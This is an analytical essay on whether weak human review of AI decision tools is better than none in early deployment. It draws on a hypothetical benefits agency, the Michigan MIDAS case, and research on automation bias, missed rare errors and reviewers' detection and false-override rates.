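# Is weak human oversight better than none in early AI deployment?

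## What is weak human oversight being compared with?

Human oversight means having people watch an AI system, check its outputs, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers under the Act should be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own overreliance on the system, and disregard or reverse its outputs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that prescribe some form of human oversight for government algorithms.

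It is less clear whether poor oversight is worth having, and the question matters most when a system is new, because nobody yet knows all the ways it can fail. Some argue that even a bad reviewer is useful at that point, since she will stop some errors and discover others that nobody expected. Others argue that a token reviewer lets everyone go without better oversight. Both sides compare weak oversight with "none", but they often mean different things by it.

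### A benefits office and its new tool

Suppose a housing benefit agency uses an AI tool to assess claims. For each claim, the tool compares the applicant's papers with payroll records and recommends that the agency pay, refuse or open a fraud inquiry. A caseworker sees the recommendation before any letter goes out. The caseworker's check is a human review step, meaning a point at which a person can approve, change or stop an AI system's output or action in an individual case. A yearly audit of the tool is also human supervision in the ordinary sense, but it isn't a review step because it doesn't let anyone intervene in an individual claim. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make the same distinction in their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, where a "human in the loop" is a person involved in one particular algorithmic decision.

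Now suppose the caseworker has four minutes per claim. She cannot see the payroll records behind the recommendation, and her manager questions her when she disagrees with the tool too often. She approves most of its mistakes. This is a weak review, a human review step that catches only a small share of failures because the reviewer lacks time, knowledge, attention or authority. More time would not necessarily make her more attentive, because people tend to scrutinize a machine's output less than the evidence warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

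*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening the reality. This is close to a nominal control, a safeguard that exists on paper but has little or no measured effect. Weak review is not necessarily nominal. A caseworker who stops only one wrong refusal in five is a weak safeguard, but she still makes a difference to the families whose refusals she stops.

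The agency should estimate her detection rate, *d*, which is the share of failures passing her that she notices and stops. It can do this by slipping known mistakes (seeded errors) into her queue and counting how many she catches. It should also count her false overrides, the correct recommendations that she changes into wrong ones.

A quick review is not necessarily a weak one, since a glance is enough to catch a letter with a blank where the name should be. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight, while high-risk uses call for formal and fail-safe processes.

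Some of the tool's mistakes will recur. If it counts foster-care allowances as wages, it will do so for every foster family that applies. This is a failure mode, a distinct way a system goes wrong that can recur across many cases. Until somebody responsible for the tool identifies it, it is an unknown failure mode, and no test or rule targets it. Early deployment is the period of real use before people have found and recorded a system's main failure modes. This period has no natural end, so a careful agency would set an exit criterion beforehand, a condition for when to end, replace or strengthen the review step.

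### Three meanings of "none"

Saying the caseworker is better than nothing could mean comparing her with any of three alternatives. The first is the same tool, launched on the same day, with nobody checking it. The second is no deployment yet, with the agency deciding claims the old way while it tests the tool for longer. The third is deployment without her but under a stronger control, which is a safeguard with a much higher catch rate than weak review, such as a technical limit, prior testing or a restriction on use. For example, the agency might let the tool approve claims but never refuse one.

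An invented example shows how much these alternatives can differ. The tool gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. The caseworker has a detection rate of 0.2, so she stops 10 of those errors, but she also wrongly overrides 2 correct decisions, which leaves 42 claims wrong. The stronger control would stop 40 of the 50 errors. Under the old procedure, caseworkers got 30 claims wrong.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
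|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50 |
| Tool with weak review | 42 |
| No tool yet | 30 |
| Tool under a stronger control | 10 |

In this example, weak review leads to fewer errors than the unchecked tool but more than every other alternative. That ranking depends on the inputs. If the old procedure produced 60 errors, launching with the caseworker would be better than waiting. If she made 12 false overrides instead of 2, the total would rise to 52, which is worse than using the same tool with no review. The agency could also have both the caseworker and the stronger control, so her presence prevents the stronger control only if it is the reason nobody adopts it.

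A similar real case comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to look for fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of findings that involved a human reviewer. The figures come from a news report rather than an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed. Still, the reviewed process looks like a large improvement over the machine alone.

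If the alternative is leaving the system off, a process that gets 44 of every 100 accusations wrong is very hard to defend, though a proper comparison would need the error rate of the investigators who previously did the work. A rule against taking anyone's money until that person had responded to the accusation might have prevented much of the damage without a reviewer. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

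### Stopping an error and finding one

The table counts only the wrong letters that the caseworker stops. It doesn't count the possibility that she might also tell somebody that foster families keep getting refused. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a useful distinction between control and oversight. Control, such as a limit built into the software, operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight, such as an appeals office that reverses wrong refusals or a register of near misses, either comes afterwards or sits at the level of policy and management. It mostly detects failures, remedies them, or gives people an incentive to avoid the next one.

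Oversight prevents harm only through control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses. This protects people only if someone then fixes those weaknesses or restricts the system. Similarly, an alarm that reports unusual behaviour must reach someone with the power to intervene.

The caseworker exercises control when she holds back a wrong letter and oversight when she reports a pattern. Manheim and Homewood admit that the label depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line can count as part of the line or as a separate check on it. They care less about the label than about whether managers write down which risk the person addresses, what makes the method feasible and how it can fail.

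For organisations with nothing better, they suggest a crude measure of the share of failures corrected, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. The result can be much smaller than the detection rate alone suggests. If the caseworker sees half of the tool's recommendations, spots a fifth of the wrong ones among them, and gets nine in ten of those corrected, then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9%, of all failures are corrected.

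*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes where a caseworker's reports should go. It separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from a systemic layer, in which developers review aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker can report a problem to the developers if there is a way to do so. If there isn't, she will go on missing four in five foster claims and correcting the rest one at a time.

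### The two arguments

The case for weak review in early deployment can be set out like this:

1. Tests and rules can target only the failures that someone has thought of.
2. When a system first goes into use, some of its failure modes are unknown.
3. A person needs no list of failures in order to notice something odd.
4. Early volumes are small, so a person can look at a good share of the cases at modest cost.
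5. Therefore some human review, even weak review, beats none during early deployment.

The first two premises are well supported. Manheim and Homewood point out that advance control depends on defined limits, and that humans must stay involved to some extent where those limits are incomplete. Engineers can fully automate a fuel injector because they can formalise the conditions it will operate in, but nobody can do this for the paperwork of everyone who might claim housing benefit. Testers also have blind spots, and tend to come to focus on the failures that are easy to test for.

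The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the weakest. A reviewer can notice something odd only if she can see it. Gaube and colleagues identify three conditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must pick it out, and she must interpret it correctly. The foster family's claim does not meet the first condition, because the caseworker sees a plausible figure on the line for wages.

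Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons reviewers miss failures. Sometimes they make ordinary human mistakes, which a second look can help catch. Other times they lack the understanding needed to find that kind of failure, and further review doesn't help. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors that nobody warned them about.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the agency. A pilot with 200 claims a week satisfies it. Michigan's system did not stay near that size. The state reversed 44,000 fraud cases, according to the Associated Press headline that Crootof and colleagues cite.

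Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only in comparison with the unchecked tool, and only if false overrides do not cancel out the gain. The premises do not show whether the agency should have waited or stopped the tool from refusing claims.

The counterargument runs:

1. Organisations, regulators and the public treat the presence of a reviewer as evidence that somebody has the system under control.
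2. People who believe this adopt fewer stronger controls, or give up ones they already have.
3. Those stronger controls would have prevented more harm than weak review does.
4. Therefore adding a weak review step can leave people worse off than they would have been without it.

The mechanism in the second premise is displacement, which means losing a stronger control that people would have adopted or kept without the weaker one. Many specialists endorse the first premise. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, Green of a false sense of security, and Manheim and Homewood of "safety-washing", by which they mean safeguards that provide assurance without substance. These are informed judgements about how institutions behave, but they do not measure how many stronger controls reviewers have displaced.

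*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, explains why an agency may not make its review strong, even if that seems the obvious solution. With a narrow tool, the division of labour works because the human only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context that she knows. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the organisation hoped to save by adopting it. The paper calls the combination of full savings and real oversight incoherent, which goes a little far, since checking a cited payslip can be quicker than reading a whole file. But the pressure to save time and expertise does push review towards the weak end, even when the procedure manual requires more.

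The second premise is a causal claim, and the dispute depends largely on whether it is true. If the agency would have launched its tool unchecked anyway, removing the caseworker would not lead to a stronger control. But if ministers or judges would have refused to allow an unchecked launch, her presence may be the reason a bad tool was launched. Both arguments can be right about the same caseworker, because she can catch errors that the tool alone would have let through and also be the reason nobody imposed a limit that would have caught far more.

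### What the person is there to do

All of this assumes that the caseworker is there to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues find nine reasons why policymakers put humans in the loop, and catching mistakes belongs to only one of them. The person may:

- correct the system, whether its plain errors, its bias or its poor fit to unusual circumstances;
- act as a fallback when it breaks down;
- give reasons for decisions, so that they seem legitimate;
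- protect the dignity of the people the decisions affect;
- take responsibility, or absorb the blame;
- stand in as proof that somebody has done something;
- slow the process down;
- keep a human job in existence;
- link the system to its users.

A reviewer who catches no errors can still do several of these jobs. She slows the letters down, and her name is on the file when things go wrong. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins. A 2025 essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog raises a similar doubt about whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. An agency that never decided which job it wanted done can't tell whether the caseworker does it well, and when someone shows that she fails at one job, the agency can always point to another.

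Green, the best-known critic of oversight rules, writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He wants an agency to justify its choice of an algorithm in writing before adopting it, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. As a rough guide, he suggests that an algorithm can do most of the deciding when it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but that people should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision depends on individual circumstances. An untested tool for judging housing claims falls, on most readings, into the second category, so Green's default would be for the agency to leave it switched off.

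## How often do reviewers catch errors they were not told to expect?

The case for weak review assumes that people can notice something odd without a list of failures to look for. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption for decades, first on people watching instruments and reading scans, and more recently on people checking AI. Most results are discouraging. The best evidence in the reviewers' favour comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff could still see the records that a tool was misreading.

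### Catches and false overrides

The housing agency can't judge from a detection rate alone whether a caseworker's review is worth having, because she also reviews correct recommendations. If the tool processes 10,000 claims and gets 1% of them wrong, she can correct 100 recommendations but could also wrongly override any of the other 9,900.

| Detection rate | Share of correct outputs she overrides | Errors stopped | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
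|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 218 |

A reviewer who catches four errors in five sounds excellent, but if she also overrides 2% of the correct outputs, she leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions as the tool would alone. In general, if *p* is the tool's failure rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, review reduces the number of errors only when

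*d* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*).

With 1% failures and a detection rate of 0.2, *f* has to stay below about 0.2%, or one wrongly changed decision in every 495 correct ones. That is hard to achieve with four minutes per claim. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the limit rises to 2.2%, or one in 45. Reviewers can therefore make more mistakes and still help when a tool is new and unreliable. As engineers fix the tool, a reviewer who works the same way can go from reducing errors to adding them.

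This count gives all errors equal weight, but they often differ in severity. If the errors the caseworker catches would have made families lose their homes, while her false overrides only delay a payment, the agency might give each catch ten times the weight of a false override. By that measure, she does far more good than harm when she stops 20 errors and adds 50.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory explains why reviewers who catch more errors also tend to overturn more correct outputs. A reviewer steps in when the evidence that something is wrong passes her threshold. Telling her to be more critical lowers that threshold, so she steps in more often, whether the output is wrong or correct. To catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs, the agency has to help her tell good outputs from bad ones, for example with a clearer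 screen, more time or better training.

### Rare targets

In a standard laboratory search, the target appears in half of the images, but a doctor reading mammograms in North America will find only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) therefore tested how well people find targets that rarely appear. People searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and the researchers found "disturbingly inaccurate performance" when the target was rare.

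Others have since found the same effect. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

Rarer targets are even harder to spot. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game where players look for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

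This matters for AI tools because a tool's overall failure rate can combine many separate failure modes, each much rarer than the total. Mitroff makes a similar point about mammograms, where cancer may be present in about one exam in 100 but any particular marker can be ten times rarer. A housing tool that gets 1% of claims wrong might count foster-care allowances as wages in only one claim per 1,000. The players also knew which items to look for, while the caseworker has no list of errors to check for.

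Researchers disagree about why people miss rare things. Mitroff thinks searchers learn how often each item appears and stop prioritising the rare ones. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% target prevalence among 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If this is right, giving the caseworker a longer list of things to check won't help much when her attention wanders.

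Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. A lower threshold would have the same effect, so this remedy could leave the reviewer in the table worse than before. An agency that plants known errors in a queue to measure *d* may also change it.

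### Unexpected targets

To catch an unknown failure mode, a reviewer has to notice something nobody told them to look for. In the best-known laboratory equivalent, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five chest scans each. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers faded a picture of a gorilla in and out over five images, close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

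Twenty of 24 radiologists checking CT scans for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scans, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something obvious because attention is on another task.

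The gorilla in the scans was not a sign of disease, and missing it would harm no patient, so the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists miss unexpected disease. It does show that people can look at something without noticing it. The radiologists were searching for bright nodules, whereas the gorilla was dark. A caseworker who has learned to check names, dates and signatures may similarly miss a wrong figure for wages. A checklist of known errors could make this worse by directing her attention to those errors.

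Finding one error can also make a reviewer less likely to notice others. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes evidence of this among radiologists looking for abnormalities in an image. A caseworker who has just corrected a misspelt name may feel she has finished checking.

Expertise helps somewhat. None of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla, while four of the radiologists did. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can sometimes increase inattentional blindness, so hiring more expert reviewers is not a reliable way to catch unexpected errors.

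### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied how people monitor automation that fails only once during a 30-minute session. In a flight simulation, one group did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring at the same time, while another only monitored the engines. A third group did a much simpler visual watching task.

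People doing all three jobs were worse at spotting this failure than at spotting engine malfunctions when they had manual control. In that group and in the simple watching task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. People who had only the complex display to monitor did equally well early and late, so detection does not always get worse over time.

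In a related experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor automation whose reliability either stayed constant or went up and down. After about 20 minutes, people detected failures much less often when reliability was constant, which the researchers called complacency. This effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently.

The simulator sessions lasted only half an hour, so the 20-minute figure may not hold over a year in a benefits office. But the finding is still relevant to the caseworker, because she has other things to do in her four minutes, such as answering the phone and drafting the letter, and her tool may well become more consistent as its developers fix it. An erratic new tool would keep her more alert, which is a point in favour of review early on.

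### When the machine answers first

In these experiments people mostly had to notice something for themselves. Someone reviewing an AI's output usually also sees its recommendation, which can lead to automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides this bias into two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the caseworker passes a fraudulent claim that the tool called clean. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the caseworker signs a refusal that the tool wrongly recommended.

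Dratsch and colleagues measured how strongly wrong advice can pull on experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these were the shares of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

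| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but the best readers still lost more than a third of their accuracy. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product would rarely get three in ten wrong after a perfect start, so the size of these drops doesn't carry over directly to clinics.

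Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained physicians diagnosed cases with advice from a large language model. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among those given error-free advice and 73.3% among those given some flawed advice.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

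*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an unannounced failure. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks.

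The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there was an override. The physicians therefore detected about 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the first block, the physicians did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 90%. To bring the score down to 81%, they must have overturned at least about one in 11 correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of the wrong ones. A caseworker who did that in the 10,000-claim example would spoil over 900 correct decisions to fix at most 100 wrong ones. Laboratory volunteers judging isolated heart sounds, half of them abnormal, may override more freely than she would, but spoiling just over 100 correct decisions would outweigh all the errors she could catch.

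After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Their average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI went from mostly right to always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues had hoped that making people commit to an answer first would help. Half of the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. This made no difference overall, but in the last block these physicians did worse than those who saw the recommendation first, at 52% against 65%.

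The judge-first group also gave the researchers a measure of physicians' unaided accuracy, which held steady through all four blocks. These physicians were right more often before they saw the AI's recommendation than after. But their confidence in their first answers fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the physicians had come to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

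Other evidence favors judging first. Researchers interviewed for *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, found that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Schlicker's groups had 24 people each and showed no overall difference, which suggests that judging first is an unreliable remedy, but not that it does harm.

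In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture as an extra clue that something was wrong. They can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. But the physicians' unaided accuracy did not drop significantly in that block, so the mismatch alone probably doesn't explain much of the damage.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight, which match two of the alternatives in the housing example. One is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, which is deployment without review. The other is that they should do no worse than the person alone, which is no deployment. In the first block, physicians using the badly broken tool did not do better than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did, but they did worse than physicians working without AI.

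Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of such experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people can worsen a good system's results and that a poor system can worsen people's. A 2026 scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of its 57 studies, and clinicians who trusted the AI too little in others. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

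A weaker source reports better results for teams. A doctor's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, cites an unnamed analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. A hospital could reasonably give its doctors an AI because of the seven-point gain, but we can learn little from it about whether the doctors are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

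### Reviewers who had a warning

Reviewers might do better if someone told them what was wrong with the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something close to this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design.

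The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and showed each 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some chose between the applicants without AI help. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

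Despite the warning, the professionals who used the generic AI followed it about as often as the other group followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither men nor women, and with the generic AI they disadvantaged women and applicants from Italy.

The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still influenced the professionals enough to reverse the direction of their discrimination, so blind obedience can't explain the reversal.

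The experiment has a weakness as a test of oversight. The professionals earned money according to how well their chosen applicants performed or how much they repaid, not how fairly they chose, so some may have treated gender as useful information. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer who knows about a fault may therefore leave it alone because she doesn't think correcting it is her job.

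Discrimination is also hard for a reviewer to detect from individual decisions. Choosing one man over one woman can be reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many such choices. A caseworker who handles claims one at a time has the same trouble with any failure that looks plausible in each case.

### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The strongest field evidence for reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

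For some time, nobody noticed that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, which meant workers saw scores that were too low or too high. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. After the launch, they still screened in around 45% of calls, but they chose more cases with high recalculated scores and fewer with low ones. Yet their decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores on their screens.

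The difference was largest where the tool had underestimated the risk. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. Their concern was justified, because after visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of these underestimated referrals, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

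Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. They therefore distinguished wrong labels from the rest, but by a fairly modest margin, and they also overrode many correct labels. Not all of those overrides were mistakes, because the score was only one of several factors workers were supposed to consider. If the 43% is quoted as a detection rate, the 34% should be quoted with it.

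De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the workers having information that the tool lacked. The workers heard the call, and they could open the county's data system, where a family's history was still correct when the tool had read it as zero. They had time to inspect these records and had learned to make decisions from them before the tool existed.

The tool showed workers a number without an explanation. This may have helped, because workers given a neat summary of the inputs might have stopped opening the original records. It may also have hidden the fault, because workers who saw a row of implausible zeros might have worked out what had gone wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possibilities but can't decide between them because their study was retrospective.

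The study doesn't show that the call workers detected a malfunction. They could have made many of the same decisions without suspecting one, by giving weight to what they had heard and read. The outcome for a child whose risk was underestimated would be the same either way, but the county is much less likely to learn of the fault if the workers don't suspect it.

### What raises and lowers the detection rate

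To stop a failure, a caseworker must have the evidence, notice it, trust it over the tool's recommendation, and act on it. The chances multiply, so if each of these four steps goes right half the time, she stops one failure in 16.

A reviewer first needs evidence of the error, because without it she cannot catch the error, however attentive she is. Giving the housing caseworker the payroll records would probably help more than telling her to concentrate. Yet the physicians had the heart sounds and still abandoned correct answers. The call workers likely did better because they had information the tool lacked and long practice in using it, while only a sixth of the physicians had used digital auscultation before. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it compares two very different studies.

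Reviewers' attention depends a good deal on how managers arrange the job. They catch more errors when checking is their only task than when they also have other work. They keep looking when failures are frequent, but after a long run of correct outputs they come to think that looking is pointless. They may catch a failure that is obvious in a single file, but they have almost no chance of catching one that shows up only across hundreds of files.

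What managers tell the caseworker about the tool affects whether she trusts her own judgment over it. If they tell her it is 96% accurate, she may assume that she is the one who is wrong when she disagrees with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it. Overriding the tool is easier if she knows that doing so is part of her job and her manager doesn't question her each time.

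Several of these conditions are most favorable just after launch. Staff still remember how to decide claims by hand, and the tool makes errors often enough to keep them suspicious. The high failure rate also means they can make more false overrides and still prevent more errors than they cause. New hires who have never worked without the tool may lack the practice that helped the Allegheny workers.

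The agency also needs to be careful about how it estimates *d*. If it plants letters with missing names in the caseworker's queue and she catches nine in ten, her detection rate for the foster-care error could still be zero, because the test only measured how well she catches missing names.

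## What can a weak review step reveal about unknown failures?

Suppose the caseworker stops only 15% of the refusals in which the tool has counted a foster-care allowance as wages. If she reviews ten such refusals, she has about an 80% chance of stopping at least one, though only about six chances in a billion of stopping all ten. If she records the error and a developer traces its cause, the agency can fix the tool for every foster family that applies later.

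The best argument for weak review in early deployment is that one recorded catch can be enough to reveal a failure mode, even though preventing the harm would require catching every instance. A simple probability calculation shows how strong this argument is.

### The chance of finding a failure mode

Let *p* now stand for the frequency of one failure mode, rather than the tool's overall failure rate, and let *n* be the number of cases the caseworker reviews. A case contains the failure with probability *p*, and she notices it with probability *d*, so each case has a *p* × *d* chance of producing a catch. The chance of no catch in one case is 1 − *pd*, and the chance of no catch in *n* cases is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Her chance of catching the failure at least once is therefore

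1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If the foster-care error affects one claim in 1,000, her chances look like this:

| Claims reviewed | *d* = 2% | *d* = 15% | *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 14% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 33% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, a reviewer needs to check about 3/(*pd*) cases for a 95% chance of discovering a type of failure, where *p* is the share of cases that contain it and *d* is the chance that she catches it when it appears. A caseworker who catches 15% of errors needs nearly seven times as many claims as a perfect reviewer to have the same chance of discovery.

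While the agency waits for the first catch, families receive wrong refusals. The first catch takes an average of 1/*d* failures, so with *d* at 0.15, between five and six get through beforehand on average, however rare the failure is. About one time in ten, 14 or more will get through. The agency can pay back six families it wrongly refused, but these odds would be unacceptable for a machine whose every failure could kill someone.

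A pilot's low volume makes review manageable but slows discovery. At 200 claims a week, the caseworker has a 53% chance of catching the foster-care error within 25 weeks, and needs almost two years to reach 95%. If the developers dismiss her first report as a one-off and investigate only after a second, the chances of an investigation within those same periods are 17% and 80%.

### When more cases do not help

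The formula assumes that the caseworker has some chance of noticing the failure. If her screen shows only a plausible figure for wages, *d* is zero, and so is her chance of discovering the error, however many claims she reviews.

An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose two offices each stop 15% of the tool's errors. In one, the staff have a 15% chance of noticing an error of any type. In the other, they always notice the 15% of errors that are obvious on the screen and never notice the rest. Both offices prevent the same amount of harm. But after 20,000 claims, the first will probably have found 95% of the failure modes that affect one claim in 1,000, while the second will only ever find the obvious ones.

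Real offices probably fall somewhere in between. The experiments on reviewers suggest that they are more like the first office when the evidence is on the screen but attention wanders, and more like the second when the evidence isn't on the screen. An agency that wants to discover more failures should therefore vary what its reviewers can see, perhaps by giving one of them the payroll records, before it adds more reviewers who all look at the same page.

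### Judging what nobody has seen

After a few months without any reports of a certain kind of error, the agency will want to know how common that error could still be. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* cases. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* close to 3/*n*.

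In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but 3% would still be a high rate for an injury as serious as a cut bile duct.

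*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful outputs from AI systems. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is consistent with a true rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets in the paper had 2,100. Tests before launch can therefore miss many rare failures that someone could find afterwards.

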